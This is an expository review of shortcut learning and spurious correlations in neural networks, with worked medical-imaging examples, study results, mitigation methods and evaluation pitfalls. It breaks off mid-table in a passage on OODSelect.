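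Suppose the shadow is now a number, positive for every ill patient and negative for every healthy one, and the marker is still ±1. Patients whose marker matches their diagnosis form a large majority, so they include some very faint cases, with shadow values only 0.1 from zero. The few patients with a misleading marker happen to include none closer to zero than 0.5. A rule based on the shadow alone needs a weight of 10 to give the faintest case a score of 1. A rule that uses both features can meet the same requirement with much smaller weights:

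score = 3.33 · shadow + 0.67 · marker

The squares of these weights add up to about 12, compared with 100 for the shadow alone, so the max-margin classifier uses the marker. It makes no mistakes in training. But a new ill patient with a shadow of 0.1 and a misleading marker scores 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.33, so the model classifies that patient as healthy. It misclassifies every patient whose marker is misleading and whose shadow is less than 0.2 from zero.

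Nagarajan and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let ‖w_all‖ be the size of the smallest core-only weights that fit all the data, and ‖w_min‖ the size needed for the minority alone. When the spurious feature is ±1, its weight w_sp satisfies

1 − 2√(‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖) ≤ w_sp ≤ ‖w_all‖/‖w_min‖ − 1

If the minority is as hard to fit as the whole dataset, the upper bound is 0 and the model does not use the spurious feature. If the minority is much easier to fit, the lower bound approaches 1. The proof assumes that the required weights grow with the number of examples, as they did in two standard image datasets. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect they grow because larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult cases.

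### Statistical skew

The second reason, *statistical skew*, is that training stops after a finite time. Suppose the shadow is always +1 or −1 and always matches the diagnosis, while the marker matches the diagnosis with probability p. No shadow is faint, so the max-margin classifier gives the marker no weight, however many patients fall into each group.

Gradient descent still gives the marker some weight. Every example starts with the same loss, so all have equal influence on the first step. That step raises the shadow's weight in proportion to 1 and the marker's weight in proportion to p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is 0.9 when p is 0.95. As the model fits the examples, their losses shrink and the corrections become tiny. With an exponential loss, the marker's weight settles at ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), or 1.47, while the shadow's weight grows only as the logarithm of the training time t. The ratio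 of the marker's weight to the shadow's therefore shrinks like 1/ln t. It takes about 6 million units of time to fall to one tenth and about 14 trillion to fall to one twentieth.

In this tiny example, the model still classifies all four combinations correctly. The leftover weight causes errors only if the marker is stronger or the shadow is fainter than in training.

To test for statistical skew in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images and added a spurious feature that matched the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. They duplicated the matching images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates do not move the max-margin boundary, so any effect had to come from the training process. Networks trained on the duplicated data did worse when the spurious feature changed, both on handwritten digits and on small photographs.

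Linear models do not use the spurious feature in these easy tasks if neither skew is present. On real tasks, models can fail in other ways. In one experiment, most training photographs of cats and dogs were tinted blue and a few were tinted green, with no correlation between tint and animal. The network's accuracy still fell by at least 20 percentage points when every test image was green.

### Simplicity bias

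Nagarajan and colleagues gave the core and spurious features equally simple boundaries. In practice, a corner marker is usually easier to detect than a disease. Gradient training tends to find simple rules, a tendency called *simplicity bias*, which researchers had often credited with helping networks generalise. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues showed in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) that it can also make networks ignore useful features. They measured a feature's complexity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to make the best use of that feature. A single threshold has one piece, while a feature whose positive and negative examples alternate in seven bands needs six.

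In one experiment, each image had a handwritten digit at the top and a photograph of a vehicle at the bottom. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to predict the label. Four common types of network reached 100% accuracy using only the digits. Swapping the vehicles at random had no effect on their outputs, but swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. One of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to classify the vehicles alone, so the vehicles were not too hard to learn.

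In another experiment, the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of the seven-band features allowed 100%. The networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on test data. When that feature was removed, they learned the complex ones and scored 100%. Simplicity bias thus reduced accuracy even without a distribution shift, and a search over training settings did not fix it. Shah and colleagues also proved that, for networks with one hidden layer and a simplified dataset, training leaves the weights on the more complex feature close to their random starting values.

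These datasets are artificial, and the idea that real spurious features are usually the simple ones was a hypothesis. Later work has strengthened the theory. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Morwani, Batra and colleagues rigorously defined the bias and established it for such networks. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that the bias can harm some groups even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because one group's examples may be more complex for the model than another's.

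*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) showed that regularisation, a common safeguard, can increase reliance on spurious features. Developers use regularisation, a penalty on large weights, to stop a model from fitting noise. Suppose the outcome equals a core feature of ±1 and a spurious marker agrees with it 95% of the time. Ordinary linear regression gives the core feature a weight of 1 and the marker a weight of 0. With a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights, the weights become 0.725 and 0.225, because splitting weight between correlated features reduces the penalty. Bombari and Mondelli proved that the penalty with the lowest test error on data from the same source lies in a range where a stronger penalty would increase reliance on the spurious feature. A developer who tunes the penalty on held-out data will therefore get a model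 that relies partly on the spurious feature.

### Model size and memorisation

A model is *overparameterised* when it has more than enough parameters to fit every training example exactly. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, studied two image tasks. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the model predicts whether a person has blonde hair, which is correlated with gender. In Waterbirds, it distinguishes waterbirds, which mostly appear against water, from landbirds, which mostly appear against land. The training method gave each combination of label and spurious feature equal total weight, regardless of how many examples it had.

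Larger models had lower average error but higher error on their worst-performing group. In CelebA, worst-group error was 25.6% for the smallest network and over 60% for the largest ones. In Waterbirds, it rose from 26.6% for a small model to at least 42.4% for models large enough to fit all the training data. These large models made no training errors on the small groups, so they had apparently memorised those examples.

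Sagawa and colleagues explain this by the number of examples a model has to memorise. In the worked example above, a model that must fit all 1,000 patients can follow the marker and memorise the 50 patients it gets wrong, or follow the shadow and memorise 200. Memorising each example requires larger weights, and training tends towards the smallest weights that fit the data, so it favours the marker. A small model cannot memorise the exceptions, and because the method counts errors on them more heavily, it does better by using the shadow.

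They proved that this can happen in a linear model. In an extreme case where the spurious feature matches the label for all but about one example in 2,000, a sufficiently overparameterised model misclassifies at least two-thirds of the examples in its worst group, while a small model can misclassify less than one-quarter. In simulations, the effect disappeared when the groups were equal in size or the spurious feature was noisy enough.

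The damage from size appeared only because the small models had benefited from the extra weight on small groups. Under ordinary training, models of every size did badly on the worst group. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, examined ordinary training more broadly and found that larger models did no worse on the worst group. Among models first trained on another large dataset, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and on a language task. Replacing an 18-layer network with a 152-layer one cut the worst-group error on Waterbirds by about 18%. Models trained from scratch did not improve with size, which suggests that the improvement came from the earlier training data and that larger networks could make more use of it.

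### Evidence from vision-language models

Models have grown much larger since those experiments. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, July 2026) tests whether this growth has removed the problem. It covers 194 public vision-language models, which learn to match images with captions. They have between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters and were trained on 13 million to 12.8 billion examples. Each model classified images by comparing them with short descriptions, without further training.

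The study used CelebA, UrbanCars and ImageNet, which is a standard test of object recognition. UrbanCars contains city and country cars pasted onto city or country backgrounds, next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow. To do well on the worst group, a model has to classify the car without relying on the background or the object. The first two rows of the table show rank correlations across all models, where 1 would mean that a larger model or dataset always had a better score. The last row shows the average effect of increasing model size while keeping the design and training data the same.

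| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with training data size | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Change with a larger model | +2.6 points | −0.6 points | −4.2 points |

Larger models were better at recognising objects in general, but not at resisting two misleading cues at once. Model size had a correlation of 0.52 with accuracy when both the background and the object suited the car, but 0.16 when both were misleading. In the misleading case, data size had a correlation of 0.54 with accuracy. The drop of 4.2 points is weaker evidence that size does harm, since 12 of the 26 comparisons showed a gain and 13 a loss. In one series of four models, listed in order of size, worst-group accuracy was 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4%.

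Sarridis and colleagues also argue that data quality matters. Models trained on a carefully filtered dataset of about 2 billion examples averaged 78.7% on the worst group in UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. The researchers attribute the 25-point gap to filtering alone, but the two averages come from different sets of models. In another comparison, models trained on DataComp-1B, a filtered version of the pool that supplied CommonPool-1B, averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, the same as models trained on CommonPool-1B. On CelebA, the DataComp-1B models did much better, averaging 81.1% against 52.7%. Filtering can evidently remove some shortcuts and leave others. The study did not include models above 3.6 billion parameters or models fine-tuned for a specific task.

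### Camera traces

Some shortcuts in large datasets are invisible to people. In 2025, Ramos and colleagues found that image models can detect which camera took a photograph and how software processed it, and that this information affects their predictions. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, August 2026) traced this effect to the training data. Photographers use different equipment and settings for different subjects. In LAION, a collection of captioned web images, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. The settings leave faint patterns in the pixels that are easier for a model to detect than the subject itself.

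To test whether the correlation causes the sensitivity, they recompressed the images in ImageNet using 22 combinations of JPEG settings. They assigned each class one combination and varied the share of images that received their class's combination instead of a random one. As this share rose, the compression interfered more with the networks' recognition of objects. The networks also became better at detecting resizing and the make of camera, although only the compression had changed. Accuracy fell on the original test images but rose on test images recompressed in the same way as the training set. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia networks showed the same pattern, with a better internal score and a worse external one.

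A similar experiment on LAION used three sets of 6.4 million images with different natural correlations between camera settings and subject. Networks trained on the set with the strongest correlation were the most sensitive to camera settings and the least accurate. Adding more images does not necessarily weaken such correlations. ImageNet-21k has more images and many more classes than the standard ImageNet set, but its correlation between compression and subject is somewhat stronger, and models trained on it are more sensitive to camera and processing traces.

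### Sentence structure in language models

Language models can similarly rely on the form of a question. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) examines *syntactic templates*, which are common sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, noun, verb. If questions about geography often share a template, a model can learn to associate the two. One model answered "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and also to the meaningless "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same structure.

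In a controlled experiment, researchers gave each type of fact its own template and trained three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 examples. The table shows how often each model completed the fact correctly.

| | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template used in training | 93% | 92% | 94% |
| Same template with opposite meaning | 90% | 90% | 93% |
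| Same template with random words | 24% | 22% | 13% |
| Template from another subject | 42% | 51% | 40% |

The models gave the same answer even when a sentence meant the opposite, and did much worse when a fact was written in another subject's template. The largest model was no better than the smallest. Random words usually prevented the expected answer, so the Paris example is more extreme than the typical result.

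The evidence on models already in use is weaker. When GPT-4o judged the sentiment of tweets, its accuracy on reworded prompts was 69% with familiar templates and 36% with unfamiliar ones. But Shaib and colleagues did not know which templates GPT-4o had seen in training, so they counted a template as familiar if the model had answered the original wording correctly. Some gap would therefore appear even if the model had only found certain prompts harder. They tested no reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. They also found that templates from unrelated tasks could make some models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

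### What more varied data can do

The case for scale is stronger when a larger dataset is also more varied. In the worked example, ten times as many X-rays from the first hospital would leave the weights at 1.39 for the shadow and 2.94 for the marker. If half the training data instead came from the second hospital, where the marker is uninformative, the marker would agree with the diagnosis 72.5% of the time across both hospitals, and its weight would fall to 0.97. The model would then follow the shadow whenever the two disagreed, and its accuracy would be 80% at both hospitals. This happens only if the second hospital supplies more than a third of the data and the model can't tell which hospital an image came from. Otherwise, it could keep using the marker for images from the first.

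This is probably why data size predicted worst-group accuracy so much better than model size did in the vision-language study, since larger web collections usually draw on more sources. It also fits Pham and colleagues' observation that earlier training helped. They cite a 2020 study by Tu and colleagues in which language models with broad earlier training were more robust to spurious correlations, but only when the task's own data included enough examples that contradicted the shortcut.

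A large dataset can also contain shortcuts too rare for anyone to notice. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern to a few images of one class in datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 images. When the pattern was random noise covering the whole image, the networks learned to associate it with the class from only one to three altered examples. Adding the pattern to other images then noticeably raised the predicted probability of that class, while accuracy on normal test images hardly changed.

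Training on data from more sources helps only with patterns that differ between those sources, so it would not stop a model from detecting chest tubes instead of collapsed lungs.

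## Training methods meant to reduce reliance on spurious features

On the Waterbirds task, ordinary training reaches 97.3% average accuracy but only 62.6% worst-group accuracy, according to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025). Most methods for closing this gap need extra information: a label for each example's group, a small balanced dataset, a first model whose errors reveal the groups, or data from several sources.

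### Reweighting and worst-group optimisation

If someone has recorded the spurious feature for every training example, the simplest remedy is to give rare combinations more weight. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, multiply each example's loss by

weight = P(y) / P(y given z)

where y is the outcome and z is the spurious feature. In the first invented hospital, half the patients are ill and the marker matches the diagnosis for 950 of 1,000 patients. Each of those 950 gets a weight of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, and each of the other 50 gets 0.5/0.05, or 10. Both groups then have a total weight of 500, and the marker no longer predicts the diagnosis in the weighted data.

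*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) changes the objective itself. Instead of the average loss, it minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

θ* = arg min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ), summing over the n_g examples in group g

Suppose the shadow on the lung matches the diagnosis for 80% of patients in both groups, and training must produce a rule based on either the marker or the shadow.

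| | Marker rule | Shadow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Marker matches diagnosis (950 patients) | 950 correct (100%) | 760 correct (80%) |
| Marker misleads (50 patients) | 0 correct (0%) | 40 correct (80%) |
| Average accuracy | 95% | 80% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 80% |

Ordinary training produces a model that relies on the marker, while group DRO produces one that relies on the shadow. Switching from ordinary training to group DRO therefore lowers average accuracy by 15 points and raises worst-group accuracy by 80 points. Reweighting gives the same result here if the small group receives more than 20% of the total weight, because the marker rule's weighted error equals that group's share of the weight, while the shadow rule's weighted error is 20%.

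Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe the algorithm that Sagawa and colleagues developed for neural networks. It updates the model on all groups at every step but gives more weight to groups whose past losses were high. It can also add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group, because models tend to do worse on new examples from small groups than on the examples they were trained on.

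A large network can memorise the 50 exceptions, which brings its training loss close to zero in both groups and leaves this objective almost nothing to correct. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined group DRO with early stopping and a strong penalty on large weights. The penalty makes the exceptions harder to memorise, although Bombari and Mondelli showed that such a penalty can increase reliance on a spurious feature under ordinary training.

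### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on a shortcut may still detect the core feature but give it too little weight. *Deep feature reweighting* (DFR) retrains only the last layer, which combines the detected features into a prediction, on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. This is fast, and only the small set needs group labels. Delzer and Bender report that Kirichenko and colleagues, who invented DFR, matched group DRO with a balanced set a quarter the size of the training data.

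The rarest group limits the size of the balanced set. If there are four groups and the smallest has eight images, the set contains 32 images. These should be new to the network, because it may already classify its training images perfectly and have little left to learn from them. Retraining the last layer cannot help if the earlier layers never learned to detect the core feature.

### Inferring the groups from a first model's errors

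Group labels are often unavailable. *Just Train Twice* (JTT) trains a first model, treats the examples that model gets wrong as a stand-in for the rare groups, and gives them more weight when training a second model. In the hospital example, a first model that relies on the marker makes 50 errors, all on patients with a misleading marker, so those patients get more weight in the second round of training.

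This works only if the first model relies on the spurious feature. A first model that followed the shadow would misclassify 200 patients, and the marker would be right for 190 of them. Giving those 200 patients more weight would push the second model towards the marker.

These methods also tend to need some group labels for tuning. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) point out in *ZIN* that JTT relies on a small labelled validation set. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) used worst-group accuracy, which requires knowing the groups, to choose the settings and stopping point for every method it compared.

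*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on how well errors identify useful examples. It studies coreset selection, which saves computation by training on only part of a dataset, and compares five ways of scoring examples and five ways of selecting them on ten datasets. One score measures how far a first model's predicted probabilities are from the correct answer. The table shows worst-group accuracy after training on 40% of the examples for three of the datasets, including CivilComments, which consists of online comments.

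| Examples kept | Waterbirds | CivilComments | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.2% | 77.4% | 58.9% |
| Largest errors | 74.6% | 63.0% | 38.3% |
| Smallest errors | 30.2% | 43.2% | 79.0% |
| Random, with groups balanced | 83.3% | 72.0% | 71.1% |

Keeping the examples with the largest errors beat random selection on six datasets, tied on one and did worse on three. On CelebA, keeping the examples with the smallest errors worked better. An example can have a large error because it contradicts the shortcut, but also because it is mislabelled or very unusual.

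The problem is worse in small selections. When Dharmasiri and colleagues kept only a few per cent of the data, choosing the examples with the largest errors gave the weakest correlation between label and spurious feature, yet the models often had very low worst-group accuracy. In several of those cases, it helped to discard the hardest 3% of examples before selecting. Even when they fixed the number of examples from each group, choosing the hardest in each group did no better than choosing at random, and often did worse. A weaker spurious correlation in the training data therefore does not guarantee a more robust model.

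### Learning across environments

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) uses data from several *environments*, such as hospitals, in which the spurious correlation has different strengths. It looks for a representation of the input, Φ, for which a single classifier is the best possible in every environment at once. Lin and colleagues express this idea as

total loss + λ Σₖ [loss in environment k with the shared classifier − loss in environment k with its own best classifier]

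The sum is a penalty for using features whose relationship to the label changes between environments, and λ sets its strength. Suppose the task is to label coloured images of digits. The digit's shape matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, while its colour matches 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. A shared classifier based on shape is 75% confident, which matches its accuracy in both environments, so its penalty is zero. One based on colour is 85% confident, which is too high in the first environment and too low in the second, so its penalty is positive.

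With a logarithmic loss and environments of equal size, the penalty for colour is about 0.01, whereas using colour instead of shape lowers the average loss by 0.14, so λ has to exceed about 14 before shape alone gives the lower total. The IRM penalty is therefore small when environments differ only slightly, and it would be zero for colour as well as for shape if colour matched the label equally often in both environments.

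Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, proved for a linear model that no amount of data can identify the invariant features in that last case. When the environments do differ, the number of examples needed from each is proportional to

k(d − k) / (E · γ²)

where d is the number of dimensions in the input, k the number of invariant ones, E the number of environments, and γ measures how much the spurious features vary between environments. Doubling γ saves as much data per environment as quadrupling the number of environments. The result assumes that the environments vary every spurious direction, since a large change in one spurious feature says nothing about another.

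IRM can also fail when the environments overlap too little. In an example from Puli and colleagues, one environment contains all the red digits and the other contains all the green ones. Because no image could belong to both, a model can learn a separate rule for each colour and satisfy the penalty without learning anything invariant. Large networks cause another problem, which Lin and colleagues attribute largely to overfitting. Once a network fits every training example, no environment's own classifier can do much better, so the penalty disappears.

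Finding invariant features may also be computationally hard. Zhou and colleagues constructed worst-case examples in which an exhaustive search would find the invariant feature from a manageable amount of data, but any efficient algorithm that did so would also solve a search problem they assume to be intractable. In their experiments on Waterbirds, IRM raised worst-group accuracy from 68% to 74%, and group DRO raised it to 79%. Ordinary training on data with a much weaker spurious correlation reached 84%, so better data helped more than either method.

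### Two worlds with the same training data

The coloured digits also show a limit of every training method used on its own. Lin and colleagues describe world A, where shape is the stable feature, as above, and world B, where colour is stable and shape is spurious. The table shows how often each feature matches the label.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A: shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
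| World A: colour | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| World B: shape | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| World B: colour | 85% | 85% | 85% |

In both worlds, shape and colour are independent among examples with the same label, so the combined data are identical if there is no record of which environment each image came from. Both features match the label in 63.75% of cases, shape alone in 11.25%, colour alone in 21.25% and neither in 3.75%. An algorithm given only these images and labels must therefore treat the two worlds the same way, even though the correct feature to use differs between them.

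Lin and colleagues trained models in each of two settings and tested them on images in which the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. EIIL infers environments from a first model's errors.

| Method | Environments given? | Test accuracy in world A | Test accuracy in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

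Ordinary training relied mostly on colour and EIIL on shape, so each failed in one of the worlds. IRM worked in both because it was given the environments. Lin and colleagues also proved more generally that, for any data produced by a process of this kind, a different process with different stable features could have produced exactly the same data.

Overcoming this limit requires additional information, such as group labels, data from several environments or an assumption about the task. A larger dataset or a better algorithm is not enough. Lin and colleagues show that the time or place of each observation can be enough under certain conditions. Puli and colleagues use the border of a chest X-ray, assuming that pixels outside the lungs contain no signs of pneumonia. JTT and EIIL rely on the assumption that a first model will mostly learn the spurious feature. This is often reasonable given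 simplicity bias, but it was false in world B.

### Comparative tests

For several years it was unclear whether any of these methods were worth using. Benchmarks from 2021 to 2024 cited by Delzer and Bender, including one by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, gave mixed results, and ordinary training sometimes matched or beat the best special methods. Two studies from 2026 found clearer benefits, but they tested the methods differently. Both made a known spurious correlation very strong in training and then measured performance on data where it was absent, reversed or much less common.

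In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained networks on three datasets in which a spurious feature matched the label 95% of the time. In one, patients' sex was correlated with pleural effusion (fluid build-up around the lungs). In another, artificial image noise was correlated with drusen (deposits in the retina). The third used digits, with line thickness as the spurious feature. The table shows the AUROC on test images in which the correlation was reversed.

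| | Digits | Pleural effusion | Drusen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Rebalancing and separation | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

Rebalancing here means repeating images from the rare combinations. The method in the last row also penalizes statistical dependence between the part of the network that predicts the disease and the part that predicts the spurious feature. Rebalancing produced most of the improvement, and the penalty added almost nothing on pleural effusion. Without rebalancing, the penalty raised the AUROC for pleural effusion only from 0.46 to 0.49.

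The benefit depended on the strength of the correlation. On the digits, no method helped substantially until the spurious feature matched the label more than 85% of the time. On the retinal images, gains appeared at about 90%, but on the chest X-rays some methods already helped at 70–85%. The older finding may therefore still hold for mild correlations. Müller and Berens did not test group DRO or IRM.

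Delzer and Bender studied a harder case, in which there was very little data. Most of their datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images. In all the versions shown below except Follicles, the spurious feature matched the label 98% of the time, so each rare group had eight training images and two validation images. Follicles is a real set of about 1,500 microscope images in which an ovarian follicle's size is correlated with its stage of development. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test images.

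| Task (spurious feature) | Ordinary training | DFR | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Smiling (watermark) | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair (gender) | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Breast cancer (hospital's colour cast) | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Follicles (size) | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters each image until the model changes its answer. A teacher then checks whether the altered image belongs to the new class. If it doesn't, CFKD adds it to the training data with its original label. CFKD had the highest accuracy averaged over groups in six of the study's nine tests.

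That result needs some caution. The teacher was a second model trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert, so CFKD had information the other methods lacked. Bender also helped develop CFKD. The comparison disadvantaged the other two methods because DFR had to reuse images the network had already learned, and group DRO started from a biased network instead of training from scratch. DFR did best on Follicles, where it had 93 images per group instead of eight.

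If a rare group has only two validation images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which makes it hard to choose the best version of a model. Group labels were also hard to obtain. Delzer and Bender tried to infer them by clustering images according to which parts of each image influenced the model. This worked well for the squares. In the smiling task, however, only 20% of the images assigned to one rare group belonged there, and in the hair-colour task the method found no usable groups.

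Results also vary with the training setup. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) applied group DRO only to the last layer and reported a worst-group accuracy of 65.4% on one benchmark, compared with a published 91.4% for group DRO. Its starting networks were trained with a deliberately simple process, and its evaluation data also differed. Published scores are therefore a poor guide to how a method will perform under other conditions.

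### The cost of removing a feature that still works

A spurious feature improves predictions wherever its correlation holds, so removing it can reduce accuracy there. Puli and colleagues measured this with NuRD, which combines the weights described earlier with a penalty that discourages the model from using the spurious feature. The feature matched the label 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in a test set with the correlation reversed. Their X-ray data came from two databases, with most pneumonia images from one and most healthy images from the other.

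| | Ordinary training, 90% match | NuRD, 90% match | Ordinary training, 10% match | NuRD, 10% match | Break-even match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 90% | 75% | 10% | 75% | 75% |
| Waterbirds | 91% | 85% | 66% | 83% | 69% |
| Chest X-rays | 89% | 75% | 37% | 61% | 61% |

The last column, calculated from the others, gives the match rate at which the two models are equally accurate. The calculation assumes that the images within each group stay similar, so that each model's accuracy changes in a straight line with the match rate. For the X-rays, ordinary training gives the more accurate model when the database matches the diagnosis for more than about 61% of patients. A hospital where the match rate stayed at 90% would lose 14 percentage points of accuracy by switching to NuRD.

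Sometimes a model also needs the spurious feature to do the task, as with the word "not" in Joshi and colleagues' example, and would make new mistakes if it ignored it.

Even where the correlation holds, the choice between ordinary training and NuRD depends on both average accuracy and how much errors matter for patients whose database and diagnosis do not match. At a match rate of 90%, these patients are a tenth of the total. The X-ray figures imply that ordinary training is right for only about 31% of them, compared with 59% for NuRD.

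## Why tests before release miss the problem

A held-out test set comes from the same source as the training data, so a model can score well on it by using the same spurious correlations and leaked information, such as the antibiotic orders among the Epic Sepsis Model's inputs.

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, measured this effect with sound recordings. They trained classifiers to tell applause from four other sounds. One classifier was trained on applause clips that all contained laughter, and another on applause clips without any. They repeated the experiment with the sound of liquid and female speech. Each score below is the average of the share of target clips that the classifier recognised and the share of other clips that it correctly rejected.

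| Training clips | Test clips with the extra sound | Test clips without it |
|---|---|---|
| Applause with laughter | 94% | 87% |
| Applause without laughter | 80% | 90% |
| Liquid with female speech | 85% | 58% |
| Liquid without female speech | 83% | 83% |

A developer whose applause clips all contained laughter would see scores of 94% and 80% and choose the first classifier. The margins of error are about 6 points, so the first classifier's 3-point deficit on clips without laughter could be chance, but the 27-point fall for liquid is far too large for that. In *SpurAudio* (2026), a benchmark for classifiers that learn from only one or five examples per class, accuracy similarly fell in steps as the test's background sounds became more misleading.

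### Underspecification

When the spurious and core features predict equally well, a held-out test cannot show which of them a model uses. Suppose the marker and the shadow on the lung each match the diagnosis for 95% of patients at the first hospital, and their errors are independent. A model based on either one scores 95% on held-out patients there. The two models disagree on 95 of every 1,000 of these patients, but each is right on half of those, so their accuracy is the same. At the second hospital, the shadow model still scores 95%, but the marker model scores 50%.

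*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process *underspecified* when it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently under other conditions. Which of these models it produces can depend on the random seed, a number that sets the model's starting weights and the order of the training examples.

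In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in their random seed. On the standard ImageNet test, accuracy varied by about 0.11 percentage points around 75.9%. That test has 50,000 images, so sampling error alone is about 0.19 points, too large to rank the 50 models reliably by their scores. Their accuracy varied far more widely on artificially corrupted images.

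Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* reports the same effect in models that read photographs of the retina. The random seed used in training made more difference to their performance when the pictures came from a type of camera absent from the training data. A hospital that trains one model and tests it on held-out images therefore does not know whether that model is one of the better or worse ones for a new camera.

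D'Amour and colleagues recommend adding *stress tests*, which can measure accuracy for each subgroup, measure it on data from a different source, or compare predictions on pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. Someone has to choose which subgroups, sources or differences to examine.

### The dispute over "accuracy on the line"

In 2021, Miller and colleagues reported that held-out scores usually predict which models will do best on data from a different source, which might make testing on such data seem unnecessary. They plotted many models' in-distribution accuracy against their out-of-distribution accuracy and found that the points lay close to a rising line, a pattern known as *accuracy on the line*. Many researchers took this as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice, because a shortcut should raise in-distribution accuracy and lower out-of-distribution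 accuracy.

The pattern concerns the ranking of models, so it can hold even if every model loses 20 points at the new site. But Teney and colleagues found in 2023 that some real datasets show other patterns, including falling lines, when the models are more diverse.

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) raises a different objection, that a rising line for a whole dataset can hide a falling line for a large part of it. An invented example with three models shows how.

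| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy at the first hospital | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Second hospital, 6,000 images where the shortcut works | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| Second hospital, 4,000 images where it misleads | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Second hospital, all 10,000 images | 56% | 63% | 70% |

Model C has the best average results at both hospitals but the worst results for 4,000 patients at the second. If nobody has recorded which images belong to those patients, testers can't detect the problem from the averages.

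Salaudeen and colleagues' method, OODSelect, searches for such images without any group labels:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data and measure each one's held-out accuracy.
2. Record whether each model classifies each out-of-distribution image correctly.
3. Choose a subset size S, and give every image j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1.
4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise

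corr(held-out accuracy, accuracy on the weighted images) + λ(S − Σⱼ sⱼ)²

The first term is the correlation across models, and the second keeps the total weight close to S. The weights end up near 0 or 1, so they define a subset. If the correlation is negative, models that do better on data from the training distribution tend to do worse on that subset.

Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality. The training images came from four public collections and the out-of-distribution images from a fifth, MIMIC-CXR. The correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86 across all 71,433 MIMIC-CXR images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 of them (77%).

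The study used 710 to 4,200 trained models for each dataset. The correlation was at least 0.8 on every full test set, but the size of the largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower varied widely.

| Test data | Images | Largest such subset |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
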